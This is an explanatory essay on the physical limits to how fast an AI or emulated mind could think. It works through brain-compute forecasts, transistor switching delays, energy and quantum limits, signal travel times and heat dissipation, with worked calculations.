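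A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. A 64-bit number can take about 18 billion billion different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at a time. Nvidia lists Rubin at 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 50,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion without that assumption.

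Comparing Rubin's 4-bit speed with an older machine's 64-bit speed adds a factor of 1,500 that comes from using less precise numbers rather than from progress between the two machines. Neural networks work well with such coarse numbers, so the gain is real for AI, but a weather simulation may not be able to use it. Rubin also has two different speed figures for 64-bit numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 200 trillion operations per second for multiplying matrices, six times Nvidia's figure for general 64-bit arithmetic.

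Peak figures also assume that every circuit is always busy. Rubin's memory delivers at most 19.2 trillion bytes per second. To reach its top speed, the chip must perform about 2,600 operations for each byte it receives, and if a program needs fewer, some circuits sit idle. A faster clock does not solve this. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) found no apparent connection between computers' clock rates and their memory bandwidth.

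Chips also lose time when one step needs the results of another. On Nvidia's previous chips, the later step might not start until the whole earlier step was finished. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin can start the later step on each part of the data as soon as that part is ready. This can make programs run faster without changing the chip's peak speed. The National Research Council criticized peak figures for not reflecting a computer's speed on useful work.

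Timing real programs is better, but the result depends on which programs are chosen. Nordhaus looked at 30 PCs that had been through two sets of office and home software tests in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 38% per year on one set and by 24% on the other. A data centre's total computing power is also a poor guide to the speed of any single task, since operators often divide a site among many users and jobs.

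### Forecasts based on the brain's operation count

Despite these problems, forecasters have often placed the brain in tables like the one above and read off the date when machines would catch up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives:

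1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Engineers of the time measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so this was 100 million MIPS. Moravec placed animals on the same scale, and put a robot with 100 MIPS, such as the self-driving van Navlab, at about the mental power of a housefly. The scale measures the computing power needed to imitate a creature's behaviour, not its skill at arithmetic. Moravec rated people's arithmetic at less than a millionth of one MIPS.

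Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed with his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that it was 10¹² in the 1970s, when he compared switching operations in brains and circuits. It rose to 10¹³ in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10¹⁴ when he scaled by volume instead. He also cited Deep Blue as support, since it matched Kasparov with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. But this supports the estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but could not measure.

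Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one from the brain's connections:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ at a hundred signals per second. Carlsmith later used an average rate of at most one signal per second. At one signal per second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's central estimate.

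Bostrom then extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He took it to mean that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, and expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Moravec thought supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, and that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ before 2030.

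Computers reached both Bostrom's lower and upper estimates of the speed that might be needed within the periods he had predicted. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. By September 2024, the largest AI data centre could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, some 2,000 times his upper estimate. By 2026, two Rubin chips together could reach a peak of 10¹⁷ operations per second, though only on 4-bit numbers.

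Progress in AI came much later. In the same postscript, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he still knew of none. In 2004, Moravec's example of current robotics was a self-navigating vehicle that ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to a guppy's brainpower. By 2024, almost twenty years after a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure for the human brain, language models could converse fluently, write working programs and answer questions in most academic fields, although they still made elementary mistakes.

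Moravec and Bostrom both allowed for a delay between the first fast enough computer and the arrival of AI, so the delay doesn't refute either forecast. Moravec thought it absurd to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, and expected humanlike machines only once the hardware was cheap, in the 2020s. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such computers. In 2008 he added that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

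The forecasts reflected a disagreement about what held AI back. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field and Moravec's adviser, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec answered that AI programs had run on computers of about one MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and improved as soon as they ran on faster ones. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, but following a road took about 100. The language models of the 2020s required both new methods and far more computing power than any machine of the 1970s could have supplied.

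Moravec was wrong about memory. He observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and estimated that a brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes, which fits the same ratio. A Rubin chip is faster than his estimate for the brain, even when it calculates with 32-bit numbers, but it has only 288 billion bytes of memory, about 350 times less than his estimate for the brain. Storing 10¹⁴ bytes would take five racks of 72 chips each.

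The end of rising clock rates matters more for another of Bostrom's arguments. He reasoned that once AI reached human level, it would think twice as fast after the next doubling of processor speed, about 18 months later, even if nobody improved the software. In 2000 he noticed that IBM's planned Blue Gene would get its power from parallel processing rather than much faster processors, and he proposed interpreting Moore's law in terms of computing power per dollar. That is a sensible way to predict when enough hardware will be affordable, but extra processors don't necessarily make a single mind think faster.

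## How fast a switch can flip

Faster switches can shorten the steps in a chain of reasoning, which extra processors cannot do. The shortest step in a processor is one flip of a logic gate, a small group of transistors that computes something simple, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". Gates in current chips flip in a few trillionths of a second, and some laboratory devices are much faster. The main obstacle to higher clock rates is heat, because billions of gates give off more of it when they flip more often.

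### From one transistor to one clock cycle

A transistor passes or blocks current depending on the voltage on its control electrode. That electrode and the wires leading to it hold electric charge, and the amount they hold per volt is their capacitance, C. To switch the next transistor, a transistor has to move a charge of C × V, where V is the supply voltage. With a current I, this takes about:

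delay = C × V ÷ I

TU Wien's *Device Delay* gives this as the simplest estimate of a transistor's speed. For typical values, *Sub-5 nm Gate-All-Around InP Nanowire Transistors Towards High-Performance Devices* (2023) assumes 0.64 volts and cites an industry target of 0.6 femtofarads of capacitance per micrometre of transistor width. (A femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads.) If a transistor one micrometre wide delivers a milliampere, the delay is:

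0.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.64 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 0.4 × 10⁻¹² seconds, or 0.4 picoseconds

Gates in a real circuit take longer, because each has to charge several other gates and the wires between them. Engineers therefore often quote the delay of an inverter, a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, when it drives four copies of itself. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) cites simulated delays of 34.7 picoseconds for an old 130 nm manufacturing process and 6.12 picoseconds for a much newer 16 nm one. *COMPOSE* (Juneja, Harish and Ranjan, 2026) reports 3.24 picoseconds for a 12 nm process from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The 16 nm and 12 nm processes are too similar to explain the nearly twofold difference, which probably comes from the type of transistor and the test conditions. A reasonable range for chips made with such processes is three to six picoseconds.

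To measure the delay on a real chip, engineers connect an odd number of inverters in a ring. The ring can never settle, because the signal comes back inverted after every trip, so it oscillates. *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip* (2026) gives the frequency for N gates with a delay of T each:

f = 1 ÷ (2 × N × T)

The 2 is there because every gate has to flip up and back down in each cycle.

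A processor's clock cycle has to be long enough for a chain of gates to flip one after another. When a circuit adds two numbers, for example, a carry may have to pass from the lowest digit to the highest. Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* lists 15 inverter delays per cycle for the Alpha 21264, a fast processor of the late 1990s, and 13 for an IBM test chip. At three to six picoseconds each, 15 delays would take 50 to 90 picoseconds, which corresponds to a clock rate of 11 to 20 GHz.

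Actual chips are much slower. The chip that Juneja and colleagues studied was designed for low energy use and runs at 1 GHz, so each cycle lasts about 300 inverter delays. The chip industry once forecast 10 GHz processors for its 45 nm generation, but those processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz in practice (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*).

A neural network can also run at gate speed if every part of it has its own circuit. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* describes a design for a small network that classifies handwritten digits using only logic gates. Its longest chain of gates takes 23.9 nanoseconds in the 130 nm process, or 689 inverter delays, so it could classify about 42 million images per second, one after another. A 16 nm version would take an estimated 4.2 nanoseconds. The machine that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined, with a circuit for every neuron, would work similarly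 on a vastly larger scale.

### Faster switches in the laboratory

Ordinary silicon transistors are still improving, but slowly. TSMC's 2 nm process is 15% faster or uses 30% less power than its 3 nm process, according to Semiconductor Digest. In June 2026 IBM announced a test chip with transistors stacked in pairs. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its own 2 nm chips (Jacobs, *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors*). Performance here means operating frequency, and IBM hopes to start production within five years, according to Mynavi News' *IBM、NanoStack技術に基づく0.7nmチップの試作に成功 2nm世代比で性能を50％向上* (2026). Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that progress has become very slow and that huge research efforts now bring small gains.

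New materials might allow a larger jump. *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) predicts gate delays of 0.15 picoseconds for carbon nanotubes and 1.7 picoseconds for molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor only a few atoms thick. These are best cases, because the simulation leaves out the stray capacitance and resistance of a real circuit. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) lists rings built from such ultrathin transistors, and the fastest has three inverters and oscillates at 91.5 million cycles per second. By the ring formula, each gate takes about 1.8 nanoseconds, about a thousand times longer than the delay predicted for molybdenum disulphide.

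Very small circuits can work at far higher frequencies than processors. In 2014 engineers at Northrop Grumman demonstrated an indium phosphide transistor amplifier that worked at one terahertz, or a trillion cycles per second. Superconducting logic represents bits as tiny voltage pulses in circuits cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. In 1999 researchers at Stony Brook University ran a superconducting circuit that halves the frequency of its input at up to 770 gigahertz.

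Light can also do the switching. In *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates*, Li, Parto and colleagues (2025) built a neural network from laser pulses that travel around a loop of optical fibre. The network sorted noisy signals into four wave shapes with 97.5% accuracy at 10 GHz, 92% at 50 GHz and 58% at 100 GHz, compared with 25% for guessing. Light takes about 24 nanoseconds to go around the loop, and at 100 GHz, 2,400 pulses enter in that time. A step that depends on light returning from the loop therefore takes much longer than one clock cycle, though Li and colleagues expect a chip-sized version to cut the trip to less than a nanosecond.

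The fastest gates use single flashes of light. In 2022, researchers from Rochester and Erlangen demonstrated a gate in which the shapes of two laser pulses encode two bits. According to Physics World's *Logic gate breaks speed record*, each pulse sets off a burst of current in a strip of graphene between gold contacts, and the bursts either add up or cancel out. The University of Rochester puts the speed at around a petahertz, a million times that of a gigahertz computer. But the gate takes in light and puts out current, so it can't directly drive another gate like it. Tobias Boolakee, who led the experiments, expected it to be "a very long time" before a computer chip could use the technique.

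Later experiments have produced more gates of this kind. *Attosecond quantum current switching* describes several logic gates in a graphene transistor that responds to laser pulses and works in ordinary air. *Laser Pulses Deliver Ultrafast Logic*, in Optics and Photonics News, reports operations at more than 10 terahertz in an ultrathin semiconductor.

| Switch | Time per flip or operation | Basis of the figure |
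|---|---|---|
| Silicon gate, 130 nm | 35 picoseconds | Simulation |
| Silicon gate, 12 to 16 nm | 3 to 6 picoseconds | Simulation |
| Gate of ultrathin transistors | 1,800 picoseconds | Measured in a ring |
| Molybdenum disulphide gate | 1.7 picoseconds | Best-case prediction |
| Carbon nanotube gate | 0.15 picoseconds | Best-case prediction |
| Light pulses in an ultrathin semiconductor | under 0.1 picoseconds | Laboratory experiment |
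| Light pulses on graphene and gold | about 0.001 picoseconds | Laboratory experiment |

### What doubling the clock rate does to power

Charging a gate from 0 to 1 takes an energy of C × V² from the power supply. Half of it turns into heat during charging and the other half when the gate discharges. If a fraction a of a chip's total capacitance charges in each clock cycle, the switching power is:

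power = a × C × V² × f

At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock rate doubles the power a chip uses for switching. In the University of Cambridge's *Power Consumption Example*, a small chip at 1.35 volts uses 68 milliwatts at 100 MHz and 136 milliwatts at 200 MHz.

At some point, however, the gates can't keep up unless the voltage rises too. University of Cambridge's *Gate Delay as a Function of Supply Voltage* gives the delay as proportional to C × V ÷ (V − Vₜ)², where Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. If the threshold is 0.64 volts, raising the supply from 1.35 to 1.8 volts halves the delay. The example chip runs at 400 MHz at this higher voltage, and its switching power becomes:

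136 milliwatts × 2 × (1.8 ÷ 1.35)² ≈ 484 milliwatts

The table in the example lists 486 milliwatts; the difference is due to rounding. Doubling the speed therefore multiplied the switching power by about 3.6. Two copies of the chip at 200 MHz would do the same number of operations per second using 272 milliwatts, if the work could be divided between them. This is why manufacturers have mostly added circuits instead of raising clock rates.

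The H100, an AI chip, gives off 700 watts over 8.14 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. If doubling its clock rate required the same proportional rise in voltage, and all its power went into switching, it would draw about 2,500 watts, or 306 watts per square centimetre.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, engineers could raise clock rates without this penalty by making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the rule with colleagues in 1974. Suppose that every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 times its old size and the voltage falls by the same factor. The capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power changes by:

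0.7 (capacitance) × 0.7² (voltage squared) × 1/0.7 (frequency) = 0.49

The transistor's area also falls to 0.49 times its old value, so each square centimetre of the chip produces as much heat as before, even with twice as many transistors and a faster clock. If the voltage stays the same, the power per transistor doesn't fall, and the heat per square centimetre doubles.

Dennard scaling broke down around 2004. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor that year because its power density would have required awkward cooling. Voltages had nearly stopped falling, mainly because transistors leak current even when they are off. At room temperature, an ideal conventional transistor leaks ten times as much current for every 60 millivolts engineers take off its threshold voltage. They can lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, but lowering it by 120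 millivolts makes the transistor leak 100 times as much. If they lower only the supply voltage, V − Vₜ shrinks and the gates slow down.

As chip features shrank from one micrometre to a tenth of that size, leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power to about 10%, according to figures cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) Engineers later solved much of this problem with FinFETs, transistors whose control electrode wraps around a thin fin of silicon. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older kind would leak 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts.

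FinFETs did not restart Dennard scaling, because the 60-millivolt rule depends on temperature and still applies to them. Processors in 2023 ran at roughly 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but Markov and Ho and colleagues both cite about 200 millivolts as a more realistic minimum. TSMC's 2 nm memory cells work down to about 400 millivolts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node*. Markov notes that circuits running close to the threshold voltage might use 100 times less energy, but they are slower. Low voltages are therefore more useful for getting more operations per watt than for finishing each step sooner.

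### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Even a perfect transistor would give off some heat if it worked the way current ones do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy:

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature, in this case 300 kelvin (27 °C). Erasing a bit releases heat because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its old value, the information about that value ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Markov notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

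Ho and colleagues estimate that switching a present-day gate takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. That gap can't close completely, because a bit stored with only the minimum energy would flip at random. They estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum.

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit on energy use by never erasing information. An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes on the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is set to 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, and the three outputs together determine the inputs. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation.

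A reversible computer has to store intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them, and it still erases bits when it corrects errors. To get energy back from a circuit, engineers also have to charge and discharge it gradually, so the method suits slow, parallel machines better than fast serial ones. Markov mentions superconducting circuits at four kelvin that use less than the Landauer energy, but they had not been scaled up.

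### The quantum speed limit and Lloyd's laptop

Landauer's principle limits heat, and it affects speed only because a chip has to get rid of that heat. Quantum mechanics limits speed directly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least this long to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first:

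t = h ÷ 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system can therefore flip back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times per second. If it goes through a long series of different states, as a computation does, the maximum is 2E/h. One joule allows about 3 × 10³³ such steps per second. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the systems that can reach the bound exactly and finds that only very restricted kinds of states do so.

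Silicon gates are still far from the quantum limit. With 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a gate could in principle flip in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, about two to four million times faster than the gates described above. If engineers ever cut the energy per flip to Landauer's minimum, the shortest possible flip would take about 0.06 picoseconds, only 50 to 100 times faster than current gates.

In 2000, Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. All its mass counts as usable energy, so E = mc²:

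4 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Using the rate for long series of states would halve this total. The total doesn't depend on how many gates the machine has, because spreading the same energy over twice as many gates makes each half as fast.

Nobody could build such a machine with any known technology. To use all its energy and memory, it would have to control every particle and convert its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in ten billion operations, getting rid of the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing in and out, slightly more than the Sun's total output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the same laptop that are a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

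Most of the laptop's advantage over an H100 comes from doing more operations at once. It performs about 5 × 10³⁵ times as many operations per second, but each of its 10³¹ bits flips about 10¹⁹ times per second, which is only 30 to 60 million times as often as a current gate can. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁵ times per second, which is 3,000 to 6,000 times as fast as current gates and about as fast as the graphene gate of 2022. Together, the bits could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

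### How much room is left

Heat and wire delays, the latter covered in the next section, are now the most important limits on switching speed. Markov reviewed dozens of limits, from the optics of chip manufacturing to the speed of light, and judged calculations like Lloyd's "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". Energy use was the most critical limit in computer design at the time, but chips used far more energy than the physical minimum, which suggested that they could still improve a lot.

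Ho and colleagues estimated how much of that gap conventional chips could close. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy each one loses, c the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. For one operation on 4-bit numbers, N ranged from 30 to 3,000 and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Many random combinations of values from ranges like these gave a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At that limit, each operation still uses about 74,000 times the Landauer energy.

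The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the estimated maximum for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency. That estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so the maximum could be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. The estimate doesn't cover reversible logic, carbon nanotubes or computing with light.

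A 200-fold gain in efficiency would let a data centre do 200 times as much computation with the same electricity, but it would not make each step 200 times faster. At 200 times the H100's clock rate of 1.83 GHz, a cycle would last 2.7 picoseconds, shorter than the delay of a single inverter in the 12 nm process. The most efficient designs in the estimate also depend on low voltages, which make gates slower.

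## How fast signals can travel

A gate can't start its next step until the signals it depends on arrive, so a machine's speed also depends on the distance between its parts. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum, or 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3 GHz clock. Signals in a chip's wires are more than a hundred times slower.

### Wires on a chip

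A gate has to charge a wire's capacitance, C, before a signal reaches the far end. The wire's resistance, R, slows the charging, so the delay is roughly proportional to R × C. R and C both grow in proportion to length, so a wire twice as long has about four times the delay.

Engineers reduce the delay by placing amplifiers, called buffers, along the wire. Each half of a wire has a quarter of the whole wire's delay, so a buffer at the midpoint halves the total delay, apart from the time the buffer adds. With buffers at regular intervals, the delay grows only in proportion to the wire's length.

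A signal on a modern chip takes about 0.4 nanoseconds to travel one millimetre. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.15 nanoseconds, so fetching them from a millimetre away takes longer than adding them. On a square chip with 20-millimetre sides, a path along the edges from one corner to the opposite one is 40 millimetres long. A signal takes 16 nanoseconds to cover that distance, or 48 clock cycles at 3 GHz, while light would take 0.13 nanoseconds.

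Thinner wires make the delay worse. A wire half as wide and half as thick has four times the resistance, and packing wires closer together raises their capacitance. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) identifies the resulting delay as the main limit on the speed of today's chips. In copper, the usual metal, electrons travel about 39 nanometres on average between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). In wires narrower than that, the electrons keep hitting the surface and the boundaries between crystal grains, which raises the resistance further. Copper wires also need a lining to stop their atoms from spreading into the rest of the chip. Engineers can't make the lining much thinner without making the wire less reliable, so it takes up a larger share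 of the wire as wires shrink.

Ruthenium is one possible replacement, because its electrons travel only 6.7 nanometres between collisions, so thin wires affect them less. Copper is still the better conductor in thick wires. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) ranks it first among the metals it compares, before accounting for thinness and the lining, which remove much of its advantage. A new metal could slow the growth of wire delays, but signals in chip wires would probably still travel much slower than light.

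### From a chip to a data centre

Signals travel much faster between chips than on them. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives signal speeds of 50% to 99% of the speed of light for electric cables and about 70% for optical fibres. Radio waves are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, but they need a clear line of sight.

The table assumes a rack two metres tall and a data centre one kilometre across, both with optical fibre. For the brain, it uses a fast nerve fibre 10 centimetres long.

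| Path | Light in a vacuum | Actual signal | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, corner to corner | 0.13 nanoseconds | 16 nanoseconds | 60,000 times shorter |
| Rack | 6.7 nanoseconds | 9.5 nanoseconds | 100,000 times shorter |
| Data centre | 3.3 microseconds | 4.8 microseconds | 210 times shorter |
| Brain | 0.33 nanoseconds | 1 millisecond | – |
| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 95 milliseconds | 95 times longer |

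A signal can cross a rack through fibre in less time than it takes to cross one chip through ordinary chip wires. But the times for the rack and the data centre are minimums, because network equipment adds delays. The brain's figure is also a minimum, since some of its signals take up to 100 milliseconds, about as long as a signal in fibre takes to reach the other side of the world.

### The trade-off between size and speed

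Suppose the parts of a mind have to exchange signals every t seconds. Light covers a distance of c × t in that time, where c is its speed, so the mind can be at most this wide:

D = c × t

If each part also needs a reply within the same t seconds, the greatest width is half as large. Running the mind k times faster shortens the interval to t/k and the greatest width without replies to ct/k. A thousandfold speed-up therefore cuts the greatest width by a factor of a thousand and the greatest volume by a factor of a billion. If the parts stay the same size, the maximum number of parts also falls by a factor of a billion.

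The speed of light would allow a mind running at human speed to be spread across a very large machine. One thought experiment, posted in an online discussion, starts from a delay of 5 milliseconds for a signal to pass from one neuron to the next. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, slightly less than the radius of the Moon. A machine the size of the Moon could therefore run a human mind at its normal speed, as long as no connection went more than halfway through it. The machine could also control a humanlike body on Earth, but only from nearby, because at the Moon's actual distance each command would take 1.3 seconds to arrive.

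The right value of t depends on which exchanges matter. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, observed that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and concluded that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres wide, the distance light travels in 100 milliseconds.

| Speed-up | Exchange every 1 ms | Every 5 ms | Every 100 ms |
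|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 km | 1,500 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 300 m | 1.5 km | 30 km |
| 1 million times | 30 cm | 1.5 m | 30 m |

How large a system can be also depends on how its parts are connected. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, derives the bound D ≤ κvθ, where D is the system's width, v is the signal speed, θ is the time within which a signal and its reply must both arrive, and κ depends on which parts have to communicate. If every part must communicate directly with every other, κ is ½. If the parts communicate only with a central hub, two parts on opposite sides can each be vθ/2 away from it, so κ is 1. With signals at 10 metres per second and a window of 20 milliseconds, the system can be 10 centimetres wide without a hub and 20 centimetres with one. Bennett's subject is conscious experience, and the bound applies to it only if a conscious moment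 requires such exchanges. The same geometry applies to any machine that has to complete these exchanges within a fixed time.

A machine can be wider than these limits if its parts work on their own for longer between messages. Sandberg's 1999 paper measures this with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps a part can take while a signal crosses the machine. It is about 1 for a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres per second and steps lasting one millisecond. Sandberg estimated S at between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999 and warned that it was growing. For the 400-square-millimetre chip above, running at 3 GHz, S is 48, though part of the increase over Sandberg's estimate probably comes from using a more realistic wire speed.

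Lloyd uses a similar ratio to measure how parallel a computer has to be. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross his one-litre "ultimate laptop", and each bit could flip roughly ten billion times in that period. Compressing the laptop would make it more serial but would reduce its memory.

### A chip of two square kilometres

Erdil used the speed of light to challenge the proposal for hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for each connection in a neural network. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he imagined a chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits. If they were as densely packed as on an H100, the chip would cover about two square kilometres. A clock signal that had to travel a kilometre in every cycle would limit the clock rate to:

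300,000 km/s ÷ 1 km = 300,000 cycles per second, or 300 kHz

That is 300 times the brain's rate of about 1 kHz, far less than the million times claimed in the proposal. Erdil's estimate is also generous, because it assumes signals travel at the speed of light. At 0.4 nanoseconds per millimetre, a signal would take 0.4 milliseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit the clock to 2.5 kHz.

The commenter who had proposed the hardware replied that modern chips don't run on a single clock. Designers could divide the circuits among many chips, each with its own fast clock, and connect them with optical links. Each group of chips would compute one layer of the network, and the circuits would be pipelined, like an assembly line. Another participant added that the clock rate would then stay the same, but messages between distant regions would take more cycles.

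Erdil answered that the effect on the time per token would be similar. For a single chain of thought, he was right about pipelining, which raises throughput but not serial speed. Separate clocks do help, because a signal then has to travel only to the next layer instead of across the whole machine, but the distances between layers still add up. The commenter wanted to compress a 300-millisecond human response, with about 187 layers of neurons, into 300 nanoseconds. Light travels 90 metres in that time, so the layers could be at most about half a metre apart on average, even if computation took no time.

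Engineers are trying to build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, without a shared clock. In conventional designs, one timing signal has to reach every part, and its delay grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the neurons doubles the delay. ScienceBlog reports that a Yale team led by Rajit Manohar has designed a system called NeuroScale, whose neurons synchronise locally instead of relying on a master clock. The system existed only as a simulation when All About Circuits described it.

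### Heat against distance

Erdil also suggested shortening the distances by stacking the chip in three dimensions, since at such a low clock rate it might give off little enough heat to allow this. Two square kilometres of chip, cut into layers and stacked one millimetre apart, would fill a cube less than 13 metres wide. Light crosses that in about 42 nanoseconds, which would allow a single clock to run at 24 MHz, 80 times faster than on the flat chip.

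The cube would then be hard to cool. Its circuits are equivalent to about two billion H100s, which would draw 1.4 trillion watts at their normal clock rate of 1.755 GHz. If power falls in proportion to the clock rate, they would still draw 19 billion watts at 24 MHz. The cube's outer surface is only about 950 square metres, so each square centimetre would have to shed 2,000 watts, 23 times as much as on an H100. Slowing the clock to 1 MHz would reduce this to about the H100's level. The cube could then run at a thousand times the brain's 1 kHz, provided that heat could get from its middle to its surface.

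Halving the width of any such machine halves the time signals need to cross it, but reduces its surface area to a quarter. If the machine then runs twice as fast, it gives off twice as much heat, so each square centimetre of surface must shed eight times as much heat.

Sandberg worked through this conflict in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. A sphere that cools only by radiating heat from its surface can have a radius of at most:

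R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

T is its temperature, P the heat it produces per cubic metre, and σ a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 3,600 kelvin, about the highest temperature at which any ordinary material stays solid, a sphere that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre can have a radius of up to 29 centimetres, and one with the brain's power density up to two kilometres. But no existing chip works at 3,600 kelvin. At 350 kelvin, or 77 °C, the maximum radii are 0.03 millimetres and 18 centimetres respectively.

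Pumping a coolant through the machine works much better, but the pipes take up space and push the computing parts further apart. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, built from a hypothetical kind of low-energy logic. At full speed, pipes would fill more than 99% of the sphere. Slowing the logic to 3% of full speed would cut the heat to a thousandth, letting computing parts fill 86% of the volume. A large machine can therefore do more computation in total by running slowly, but this doesn't help to make a single mind fast.

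### Emulated minds in a city

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what these limits would mean for a society of brain emulations, or "ems". He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. The brain uses many slow parts working in parallel, and a faster electronic part can do the work of several of them in turn. An em running at a thousand times human speed would therefore cost about a thousand times as much per hour as one running at human speed, but about the same per thought.

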